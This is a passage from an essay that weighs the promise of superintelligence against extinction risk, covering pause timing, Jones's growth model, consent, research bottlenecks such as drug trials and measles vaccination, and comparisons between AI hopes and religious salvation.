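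He favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, because he expects safety work to be most productive just after AGI becomes possible. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests during the pause could shorten or lengthen it, if whoever is in charge is willing to act on the results.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, making AI advance more suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but his own plan is open to some of the same objections. It relies on the leading developer stopping when the technology is most valuable, and he notes that the leader is currently only a few months ahead of its rivals.

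### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones approaches the same trade-off through economic growth. In the simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year that people use it, but each year also brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones says that he made up the extinction figure for illustration. The question is when to stop. People should continue as long as

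value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ extinction risk.

The right-hand side is 10 ÷ 1, or 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States, where Jones values a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying, so the left-hand side rises. When it reaches 10, they should switch the AI off.

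How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Economists measure it with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, so people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, for any γ of 1 or more.

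Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI, with one extinction risk at the start. He also considers cases in which AI halves the death rate, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case, including those in which AI brings a singularity with infinite consumption.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
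|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite material wealth justifies very little extinction risk. If γ is 1 or less, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing. Longer life changes the answer far more than wealth does, because the extra years are "in the same units" as the years that extinction would take away. The medical promises are therefore crucial to the argument. An AI that made everyone rich but left them to die at the usual age would justify a risk of only a few per cent.

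Jones also tried giving more weight to the future, and got a result that seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. With infinite consumption, a halved death rate and very little discounting, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because so many future generations would enjoy longer lives. Bostrom also gave great weight to the future, but concluded that safety should come first. They differ mainly because in Jones's model a society that turns AI down keeps its old death rate forever. If it could adopt AI fifty years later at a lower risk, it would lose only fifty years of the benefit.

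Jones acknowledges that he leaves out both delay and spending on safety. His results therefore bear on whether to build superintelligence, not on how soon. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for the pause results, and the corrected version shows that a pause is best in some cases.

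Jones's calculations also treat a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. But as Jones notes, many people feel that extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks are lower than those in his table.

### Who may accept the gamble for everyone?

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but most of the people who would bear the risk of superintelligence have not been asked. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger. They argue that, in fairness, she should also share the benefits if things go well. They propose a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers would consider compensating people for the risk itself, since no one can compensate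 them after they are dead. This would make the gamble fairer, but the people compensated would still not have agreed to it.

Häggström argues that developers need consent, though he sees why the medical rule that each patient can refuse does not carry over. If every person on Earth could veto superintelligence, no one could build it, and the same rule would have stopped much of the technical progress that made people richer. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom and Amodei, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He calls Bostrom's silence on consent in the paper "shockingly elitist".

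Consent matters partly because people may not want what the models are built to count. Häggström expects that most people, if offered a thousand years of life at even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse, would think the question absurd. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Counting years of life leaves most of this out. An average can also hide who is harmed. Bostrom notes that his *x* can stand for the expected share of people killed. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would pass his simplest test, because the few survivors would live so long that average life expectancy would still rise. He presents that test only as a starting point, and his later models allow for people's dislike of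 such gambles and for the claims of the worst off.

Bostrom replied in the same discussion that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that it deserves study as one part of a more complex ethics. He wrote that a patient may have the final say and still want someone to set out the odds, and that such an analysis can be useful whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that nobody can take the calculation as authority to act.

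Anyone who accepts a risk needs to know how many times it will be repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance that AI development ends in extinction, in exchange for the hope that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. He calls this number his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50 per cent after 35 releases.

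At present the companies decide, in competition with one another. Quartz takes Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI to mean that the prize is too attractive to trust anyone in the race to slow down. If so, competition sets the pace, whether or not the case for haste is sound. Bostrom expects that the processes that settle the outcome will not be the most legitimate ones, and asks how people might influence them in small ways. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States, followed soon by binding international agreements.

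## Is a shortage of intelligence what keeps problems unsolved?

Superintelligence could solve humanity's worst problems only if more intelligence would remove whatever keeps them unsolved. Advocates often assume it would, since people have already solved so many problems by thinking. Critics reply that people have known for decades how to deal with some of the worst problems and still haven't done so. Both sides can point to real examples, so the answer depends largely on the problem.

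### Five kinds of obstacle

One way to find out what blocks a problem is to imagine having the correct answer on paper and ask what people would still have to do. For an open question in mathematics, they would only have to check the proof. For Alzheimer's disease, the answer might be a drug that prevents it, but doctors couldn't tell it was right without testing the drug for years. For a collapsing fishery, the answer would be to catch fewer fish, which the fleets already know.

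| Obstacle | Example | What people must still do once they have the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ideas | An unproved theorem | Check the proof |
| Slow experiments | A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease | Run trials for years to learn whether it works |
| Scarce materials | Kidneys for transplant | Find more donors or make a substitute |
| Conflicting interests | Overfishing | Get each fleet to give up part of its catch |
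| Disagreement about ends | Whether doctors may help a patient to die | Agree on what would count as a good answer |

Many large problems combine several of these obstacles, and a new idea can sometimes remove another obstacle, such as a shortage of materials. Around 1900 European farmers relied on nitrate from Chile for fertiliser and feared that it would run out. Then the chemist Fritz Haber worked out how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, which meant fertiliser could be made without Chilean nitrate. Such solutions are harder to find when people's interests conflict, because an invention that helps one side may help the other just as much.

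### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei offers a general way to ask how much more intelligence would help. Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal return to labour, and its size depends on what else is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, that is, how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

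- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only a little further ahead.
- Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks these have held back technologies that work, including nuclear power and supersonic flight.
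- Physical laws, such as the limit on the speed of light.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He argues that the returns to intelligence are high in biology because the same few researchers often make several of the major discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and because many of these discoveries came from small projects that nobody expected much of. This is reasonable evidence that talent matters, although successful researchers also attract better students and equipment, which would help them succeed again.

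Amodei's list describes the natural sciences better than it describes politics. "Constraints from humans" covers a parent who fears a vaccine, a government that protects a failing industry, and citizens who want something else. Amodei treats all of them as obstacles to a goal. But when people disagree about the goal itself, as they do over assisted dying, neither side is an obstacle.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a blunter objection in The Technium's *Thinkism*. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it cleverly enough. He asks what would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared in 2045, and answers "not much". Some believers had predicted that such a machine would solve protein folding in hours, order a set of proteins from online laboratories, and have self-assembling nanotechnology two days later.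 Kelly says they confuse intelligence with work. Nobody can learn how a cell ages just by reading the existing research, because the necessary experiments have not been done, and greater intelligence can't make living cells grow faster. Even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers still have to test them against the thing they simulate.

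Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science and generate questions no human would ask. In a later essay published on The Technium, he listed the claim that superintelligence "can solve most of our problems" among assumptions for which he saw no evidence.

Protein folding has since provided evidence for both sides. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes without running any experiments of its own, so the existing data contained much more than scientists had extracted from it. But it learned from shapes that laboratories had worked out over half a century. If those experiments had not already been done, a more intelligent program would still have had to wait for them.

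### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 what happens when engineers speed up only part of a job. The whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on the improved part, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. The rest of the job, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before.

Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test, so that discovery makes up 0.3 of the total.

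| Change | Years needed | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 7 = 10 | 1 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 1.5 + 7 = 8.5 | 1.18 times |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.3 + 7 = 7.3 | 1.37 times |
| Discovery infinitely fast | 0 + 7 = 7 | 1.43 times |
| Testing time halved, discovery unchanged | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 | 1.54 times |
| Discovery infinitely fast and testing time halved | 0 + 3.5 = 3.5 | 2.86 times |

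Most of the benefit of faster discovery comes from the first tenfold speedup. Making discovery instant would then save less than four more months. Halving the testing time helps more than making discovery instant, and it helps most when discovery is already instant, because only testing time then remains.

The law covers how long one drug takes, but not how many drugs succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates well enough for two in ten to succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each one still took seven years to test. This would not at first help a patient who needs a drug this year, but medicine as a whole would progress faster than you would expect from the table.

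Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applied similar reasoning to research in general, using 207,000 sessions in which scientists worked with the company's AI. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the paper modelled what would happen if AI did everything in a research project except the physical work. In the model, output rose 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical tasks. These estimates are higher than the 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.4) that Amdahl's law would give for the same 40 per cent, and they don't fully count the cost of equipment and materials.

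If nearly everyone used the AI of 2026, output in the model would be about twice as high in computing and 1.41 times as high in chemistry. These gains are calculated, not measured. Still, the figures come from a company that has good reason to hope for large numbers, and even with all the thinking automated, the calculated speed-up for laboratory science is less than half the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects for major discoveries in biology.

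### When a technological fix works

In 1966 Alvin Weinberg argued for technological fixes, which spare people from changing how they live. One of his examples was the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that requires a single decision instead of a daily one. Another was desalination, which would supply more water without anyone having to persuade people to use less. He also saw the hydrogen bomb as a kind of fix for war, since it made the leaders of great powers afraid to start one.

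Weinberg did not think technological fixes reached the root of a problem. According to Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?*, he argued for using them to relieve the most urgent pain while people work out more complete solutions. He asked which problems technology can help us get around. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, calls this question "Weinberg's challenge" and notes that people fight over some fixes, such as nuclear power, but not others, such as eyeglasses.

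Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed an answer in the journal *Nature* in 2008. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they wanted to help policymakers choose where to invest and know what to expect. Their three rules are, in substance:

1. The technology must itself contain most of what makes the solution work.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear criteria that few of them dispute.
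3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

*Three rules for technological fixes* compares childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both at length, but the research has done much more for vaccination. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection. Doctors can count how many children fall ill, and each new vaccine builds on methods that already work. A reading scheme depends on the teacher, the class and what happens at home. Experts argue over how to measure success, and they have no agreed method that works everywhere and that research could steadily improve.

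Sarewitz and Nelson offer these as rules of thumb, and two well-chosen examples don't prove them. But the rules help sort the promises people make for AI. A cure for a cancer would satisfy the first two, because the drug itself would produce most of the benefit and doctors could count the survivors, while an end to war would satisfy none of them. Teaching children to read might come to satisfy the rules, since an AI tutor could give every child the same patient teaching, and engineers could improve it as they improve a vaccine. But children would still have to want to use it, and many abandoned earlier kinds of educational software.

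### Proofs

A shortage of intelligence does keep some problems unsolved. In mathematics, the main thing missing is an idea, and AI has made some of its greatest advances there. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

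In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) explains that answers are harder to check in biomedicine than in mathematics. A program can check a candidate mathematical answer almost for free, often as soon as another program has produced it, while each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of an AI system's ideas is right. If each check takes a minute, the system can test a thousand ideas in about 17 hours. If each test is a three-month experiment on mice, one laboratory running them in turn would need 250 years. A hundred laboratories could finish in two and a half years, but someone would have to pay for them. A more intelligent system would need fewer attempts in either case, but only in the first case can a system make up for poor guesses by making more of them.

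Even when answers are easy to check, someone has to choose the question. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) recalls in *Claude-shaped science* that many of these results were correct but unremarkable until experts in each field steered the work towards questions they cared about. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

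### More ideas than laboratories can test

In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and other universities looked for such bottlenecks across the sciences, surveying 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half said they used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

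In the same survey, about 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

These answers fit the idea that thinking has become easier but testing has not. But the scientists were recruited through online panels, where frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, and they were judging their own productivity. A longer backlog of untested ideas also has two possible explanations. AI may be producing many ideas that aren't worth testing, in which case a more intelligent system could shorten the list by discarding them. Or it may be producing more good ideas than laboratories can test, in which case only more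 laboratories would help.

There is some evidence for the first explanation. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a study involving 6,749 scientists, found that AI models seldom propose a null hypothesis, one that expects no effect. In one example, the researchers asked how the choice of lead salt affects the quality of a solar cell's film. A scientist needs to consider that it may make no difference. A system that nearly always predicts an effect will lead people to run experiments looking for effects that don't exist. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that as reasoning becomes abundant, the hard part is choosing what to test, by weighing how plausible an idea is, what the test costs, and how informative the result would be.

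Scientists still seem to regard good ideas as scarce. Radar Digital reports that the 528 scientists Anthropic interviewed considered forming ideas and hypotheses the most important activity for new discoveries. Yet it made up only 4.2 per cent of the research sessions in Claude and 2.1 per cent in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The scientists mostly used AI to analyse data and write. Similarly, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that, among 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT, reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. So scientists have not yet tested AI much on the step they value most.

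AI may also draw researchers towards the same questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared papers that used AI with papers that did not. The study covered 42 million articles, according to *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026). Researchers who adopted AI published more, won more citations and advanced faster, but science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful. Hao, Xu and colleagues could not assign AI to scientists at random, so part of the career advantage may exist because ambitious people adopt new tools first.

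In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents thought AI would speed up discovery in their field. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this was a forecast by 250 people, who imagined a discovery that would otherwise take ten years.

### Drugs

Company leaders have made their boldest promises about medicine, and AI-designed drugs are the most direct test of those promises. A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. The first mainly tests safety in a small group, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients.

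By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug that AI had designed from the start. The best-known candidate was rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate for testing in about 18 months. Several years later, in 2025, it published the results of a 12-week second-phase trial with 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and larger trials often fail to repeat such results.

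Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition, because the chemists who found it relied heavily on physics-based computer simulations as well as machine learning.

Jayatunga and colleagues counted the clinical trial results for AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed the first phase, 21 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Of the ten that had completed the second phase, four had succeeded, which is about average, though with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. This pattern would make sense if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was not yet much better than people at working out which part of a disease to attack. Working that out requires knowledge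 about sick human bodies that nobody has fully collected.

Hall wrote in September 2026 that drug discovery had not sped up anything like as much as mathematics. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford, told Hall that robots can so far carry out only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Drugs take years to test, so most of those designed with the AI of 2026 could not have reached patients yet, and the slow progress so far is weak evidence of how good today's systems will prove to be.

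Hospitals have reasons to be careful with AI even when it is ready to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Many American hospitals bought a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and independent researchers later found that it missed two thirds of cases. Although the tool was far simpler than today's systems, a hospital could discover the missed cases only by comparing its warnings with what happened to patients.

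### Measles

A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, and two doses protect about 97 per cent of people. According to the World Health Organization, measles still killed about 95,000 people in 2024, mostly children under five. About 84 per cent of the world's children received a first dose that year and 76 per cent received a second. Stopping outbreaks takes about 95 per cent coverage with both doses.

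Those deaths are not due to a missing discovery. Most of the unprotected children live in Africa and the eastern Mediterranean, often in places where war or poverty keeps health workers from reaching them. Elsewhere the vaccine is easy to get, but some parents refuse it. A 2025 measles outbreak in Texas infected more than 700 people, most of them unvaccinated, and killed two children. Even after a vaccine exists, eradicating a disease can take a long time. Smallpox was declared eradicated in 1980, 184 years after the first vaccine.

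These figures are evidence against the claim that AI will be enough by itself, because people have had a measles vaccine for over sixty years. They are also evidence against the claim that AI is necessary. Measles deaths have fallen by 88 per cent since 2000, mostly because governments and charities delivered that old vaccine to more children.

Invention can still solve part of a delivery problem, although it won't stop a war or persuade a parent who distrusts all vaccines. Researchers in the Gambia have tested a measles vaccine on a small patch that a health worker presses onto the skin. It needs no syringe and withstands heat better than the usual vaccine, so people with little training could take it to remote villages. In a trial published in 2024, toddlers and babies who got the patch developed about as much protection as those who got an injection.

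### Ways round the bottlenecks

Amodei's main answer to such objections is that a bottleneck may not last. He expects other factors to limit intelligence at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways around them. AI might develop experiments on cells that replace experiments on animals, design a better particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. He treats only physical laws as absolute limits. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to his essay, goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that there are "0 ways" to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks, when AI will put more thought into them than humanity has ever put into any subject.

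The history of medicine gives some support to the idea that a shortage of intelligence keeps problems unsolved. Researchers testing HIV drugs once had to wait to see which patients became ill or died. Then they learned that the amount of virus in the blood predicts these outcomes, and regulators began approving drugs on that evidence within months. An AI that found a similar early sign for Alzheimer's disease would shorten trials by years.

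People must check a shortcut around slow experiments before they can rely on it. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were known to precede sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial that counted deaths, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. The reasoning was sensible, and only the trial showed that it was wrong. A more intelligent system would make fewer such mistakes, but doctors would still need results from real patients to know how many fewer.

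Nobody can rule out a way around any particular bottleneck, but this doesn't show that one exists or that AI will find it within ten years. Someone who promises a cure by a certain date needs to explain which slow step will become faster, and how.

Kapoor and colleagues want people to spend more effort on reducing the bottlenecks. They chart opinions by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. "Technological determinists" expect superintelligence to remove all obstacles. Their opposites treat existing institutions as fixed and tend to stop once they have pointed out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the analysis should start there, by asking what prevents researchers from doing more testing on computers and how regulators could change so that patients benefit sooner. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think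 that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society.

They give Amodei's compressed century as an example of determinism. This is a little unfair, because his essay lists five bottlenecks and proposes ways to reform clinical trials. The label fits his 2026 promise to investors better. The more serious difficulty is that reforming institutions involves conflicting interests. A drug company, a cautious regulator and a patient with months to live want different things from a trial, and no discovery will make them all want the same thing.

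### Bargaining and governing

Advocates can reply that AI may also help people to reach agreements. War is the hardest case. It is puzzling because, as the political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995, fighting is costly and both sides could do better by settling. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each. Country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

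Two sides may fight over something they could have divided if they disagree about their chances of winning. If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, then a side that expects an 80 per cent chance of winning will want at least 70. If its opponent puts its own chance at 60 per cent, it will want at least 50, and together they want more than there is to share. More intelligence could prevent such a war, because an AI whose forecasts both sides trusted could bring their estimates close enough for a bargain.

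Fearon's other main explanation is harder for AI to address. If B is growing stronger, A may attack now because B cannot bind itself to accept the same bargain in ten years. Better forecasts would not help and could make A more certain that it should attack. AI could monitor armies and detect cheating earlier, which would make some promises easier to trust. To guarantee every promise, AI would need the power to punish both countries, and they would have to give it that power or have it imposed on them.

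Experiments on milder disputes are promising. Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2024 that they had built an AI mediator and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It read each person's opinion on a divisive question and wrote a statement meant to win the whole group's support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, unlike a fishing fleet that would have to stay in port.

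Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI could replace the institutions through which people govern themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they argue that artificial general intelligence should not be expected to produce a bureaucracy without human beings. A government that hands a task to AI, as Albania has begun to do with public tenders, still has to decide what to buy and who should benefit.

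Intelligence helps least when people disagree about goals. If some citizens want doctors to be allowed to help patients die and others regard that as killing, an AI adviser can tell both groups what has happened in countries that allow it. Some people would change their minds. The rest would still have to settle the question by a method both groups accept, such as a vote, and the losing side would have to be willing to live with the result.

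## The comparison with religious salvation

Anyone who expects AI to end war and death, as well as prove theorems, expects far more of intelligence than it has achieved so far. Scholars of religion compare this expectation to the Jewish and Christian belief that God will end the present age, raise the dead and give the faithful a new life in a perfect world. Some critics go further and dismiss the hope because they think it is a religious belief in disguise.

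### What the two hopes share

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a dream in three parts. People hear that technology will repair a broken world, save the body from death and free the mind from the flesh. The full comparison with religious salvation has about six elements.

| Element | In Jewish and Christian belief | In writing about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fallen present | Evil powers rule the world, and people sin and die | Bodies wear out, and people manage the world badly |
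| A break in history | God ends the present age | The singularity |
| A superior being | God, or a messiah whom God sends | Superintelligence |
| New bodies | The dead rise in bodies that cannot decay | Tiny robots repair the body, or people move their minds to computers |
| The end of death | In the Book of Revelation, "there shall be no more death" | Ageing stops, and people keep backups of their minds |
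| An elect | The faithful, who recognise the signs and prepare | Supporters who see what is coming and help to build it |

The comparison fits some advocates much better than others. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts contain nearly all of these elements, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky's early "Singularitarian" writing. It fits less well for Marc Andreessen, who denies that people need saving from themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg, who mostly promises better tools.

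### Monks, roboticists and Lyft drivers

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western enthusiasm for technology grew out of Christianity. Early Christian thinkers generally regarded the crafts as humble work with no bearing on salvation. By Noble's account, the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena instead saw the "mechanical arts" as a way for people to recover some of the likeness to God that Adam had lost. In the twelfth century the abbot Joachim of Fiore taught that history was moving towards a final age on earth, so inventors could think of their work as preparing for it. Noble traced these ideas through the writings and lives of monks, philosophers and scientists to the development of nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI in the twentieth century.

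Some of Noble's evidence is direct. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who promoted experimental science, wrote in 1620 that the arts and sciences could partly repair what humanity lost at the Fall. But nearly every European inventor of Bacon's time was a Christian, so a historian would find religious language in their papers whether or not religion had led them to invent anything. The last steps in his history are also hard to trace. I. J. Good said that artificial neural networks moved him to write his 1965 paper, and Yudkowsky discovered the singularity in a book by a science-fiction writer. The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, an introduction to a series of essays on AI and religion, calls AI the latest chapter in Noble's history, but also traces Silicon Valley's beliefs to the Californian counterculture and its spiritual experiments. Those origins are much more recent than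 the ones Noble describes, although both accounts could be right.

The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, writings in which God reveals how the present age will end. These included 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, written by people trying to understand why God had let Rome destroy Jerusalem. Geraci found that the writers in both groups feel alienated from the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to live there in purified bodies. Paul told the Corinthians that "flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God", and Moravec expected people to leave their biological bodies by copying their minds into machines.

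For a book with the same main title, Geraci (2010) interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. According to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he has been a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked. Geraci's publisher states that these ideas influenced funding bodies such as America's National Science Foundation and helped to give robotics and AI research priority. Geraci also sees the money and publicity that Kurzweil's Singularity University attracted as a sign of the power of religious language. Such language may have helped in both cases, but officials and investors also had ordinary reasons to fund robotics, such as profit and military use. To show that the language had an effect of its own, a researcher would need evidence that they paid more for projects described in religious terms than for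 similar projects described plainly.

In *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied how a wider public talks by searching Twitter for that phrase. She found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019 and sorted them by hand into seven types. In the most popular tweet, a Twitter executive quoted a driver for the taxi company Lyft as saying, "I've been blessed by the algorithm", meaning that the company's software had sent the driver good jobs. Others used the phrase when YouTube recommended their videos or Spotify played songs they liked. Only seven tweets in the same period used the opposite phrase, "cursed by the algorithm".

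Singler argues that even jokes and metaphors can shape how people think about AI, because people who cannot see how a system decides may come to treat it as something that chooses among them. She counted 26 tweets, about one in seven, with specifically religious content beyond the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", such as a prayer or an altar. She calls the sample small and does not claim that the phrase is spreading. The tweets also express a different kind of hope from the belief that AI will abolish death. A driver who feels blessed by Lyft's software, for example, is grateful for a good day's work.

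Singler's earlier fieldwork, which included interviews, dealt more directly with the hope for deliverance. She describes the Turing Church, a transhumanist group that openly calls itself religious. One of its founders, Giulio Prisco, expects people to find gods among the stars, build gods in the form of AI, become gods themselves and resurrect the dead. Prisco intends the likeness to religion, but he says that most transhumanists prefer to leave God out, so his church is poor evidence of what they believe.

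### Descent, likeness and truth

People draw three conclusions from this research. The first is that the hope for AI descends historically from religion, a claim that requires evidence that one person passed the idea to another. The second is that the hope for AI and the hope for religious salvation have a similar structure, which a scholar can show by comparing texts even if the writers never heard of each other. The third is that the hope for AI is false.

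An idea can come from religion, or resemble a religious idea, and still be true. In 1931 the physicist Georges Lemaître, who was also a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The idea resembled the creation story in Genesis, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who disliked it, suspected that religion made it attractive. In 1965 astronomers reported a faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and most of their colleagues accepted that Lemaître had been broadly right. They needed observations to judge his theory, because neither his priesthood nor the theory's resemblance to Genesis could show whether it was true.

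In *Appendix L*, Bess places Kurzweil in a line with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin, who both saw history as long progress towards a spiritual goal. Bess concludes that such visions are "inescapably metaphysical" and rest on faith. That is a fair description of Kurzweil's belief that the universe has a purpose, but a poor one of his forecast that AI will match human abilities by 2029, which people will be able to check. Both appear in the same books, but the forecast could be true even if the belief about purpose makes no sense.

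The comparison can still weaken one kind of evidence, which is the confidence of believers. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,

odds that the rescue is coming, given that people believe in it = earlier odds × P(belief | it is coming) ÷ P(belief | it is not coming).

If people long for rescue so strongly that they would believe in it just as readily whether or not it was coming, the two probabilities on the right are equal and their belief leaves the odds unchanged. A Christianity Today article on recycled religious ideas in Silicon Valley quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sometimes suspects that much of the enthusiasm for AGI is "misplaced religious impulses". If he is right, the enthusiasm is weak evidence about AGI, and laboratories and clinical trials are better places to find out whether it will cure diseases.

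### When the date passes

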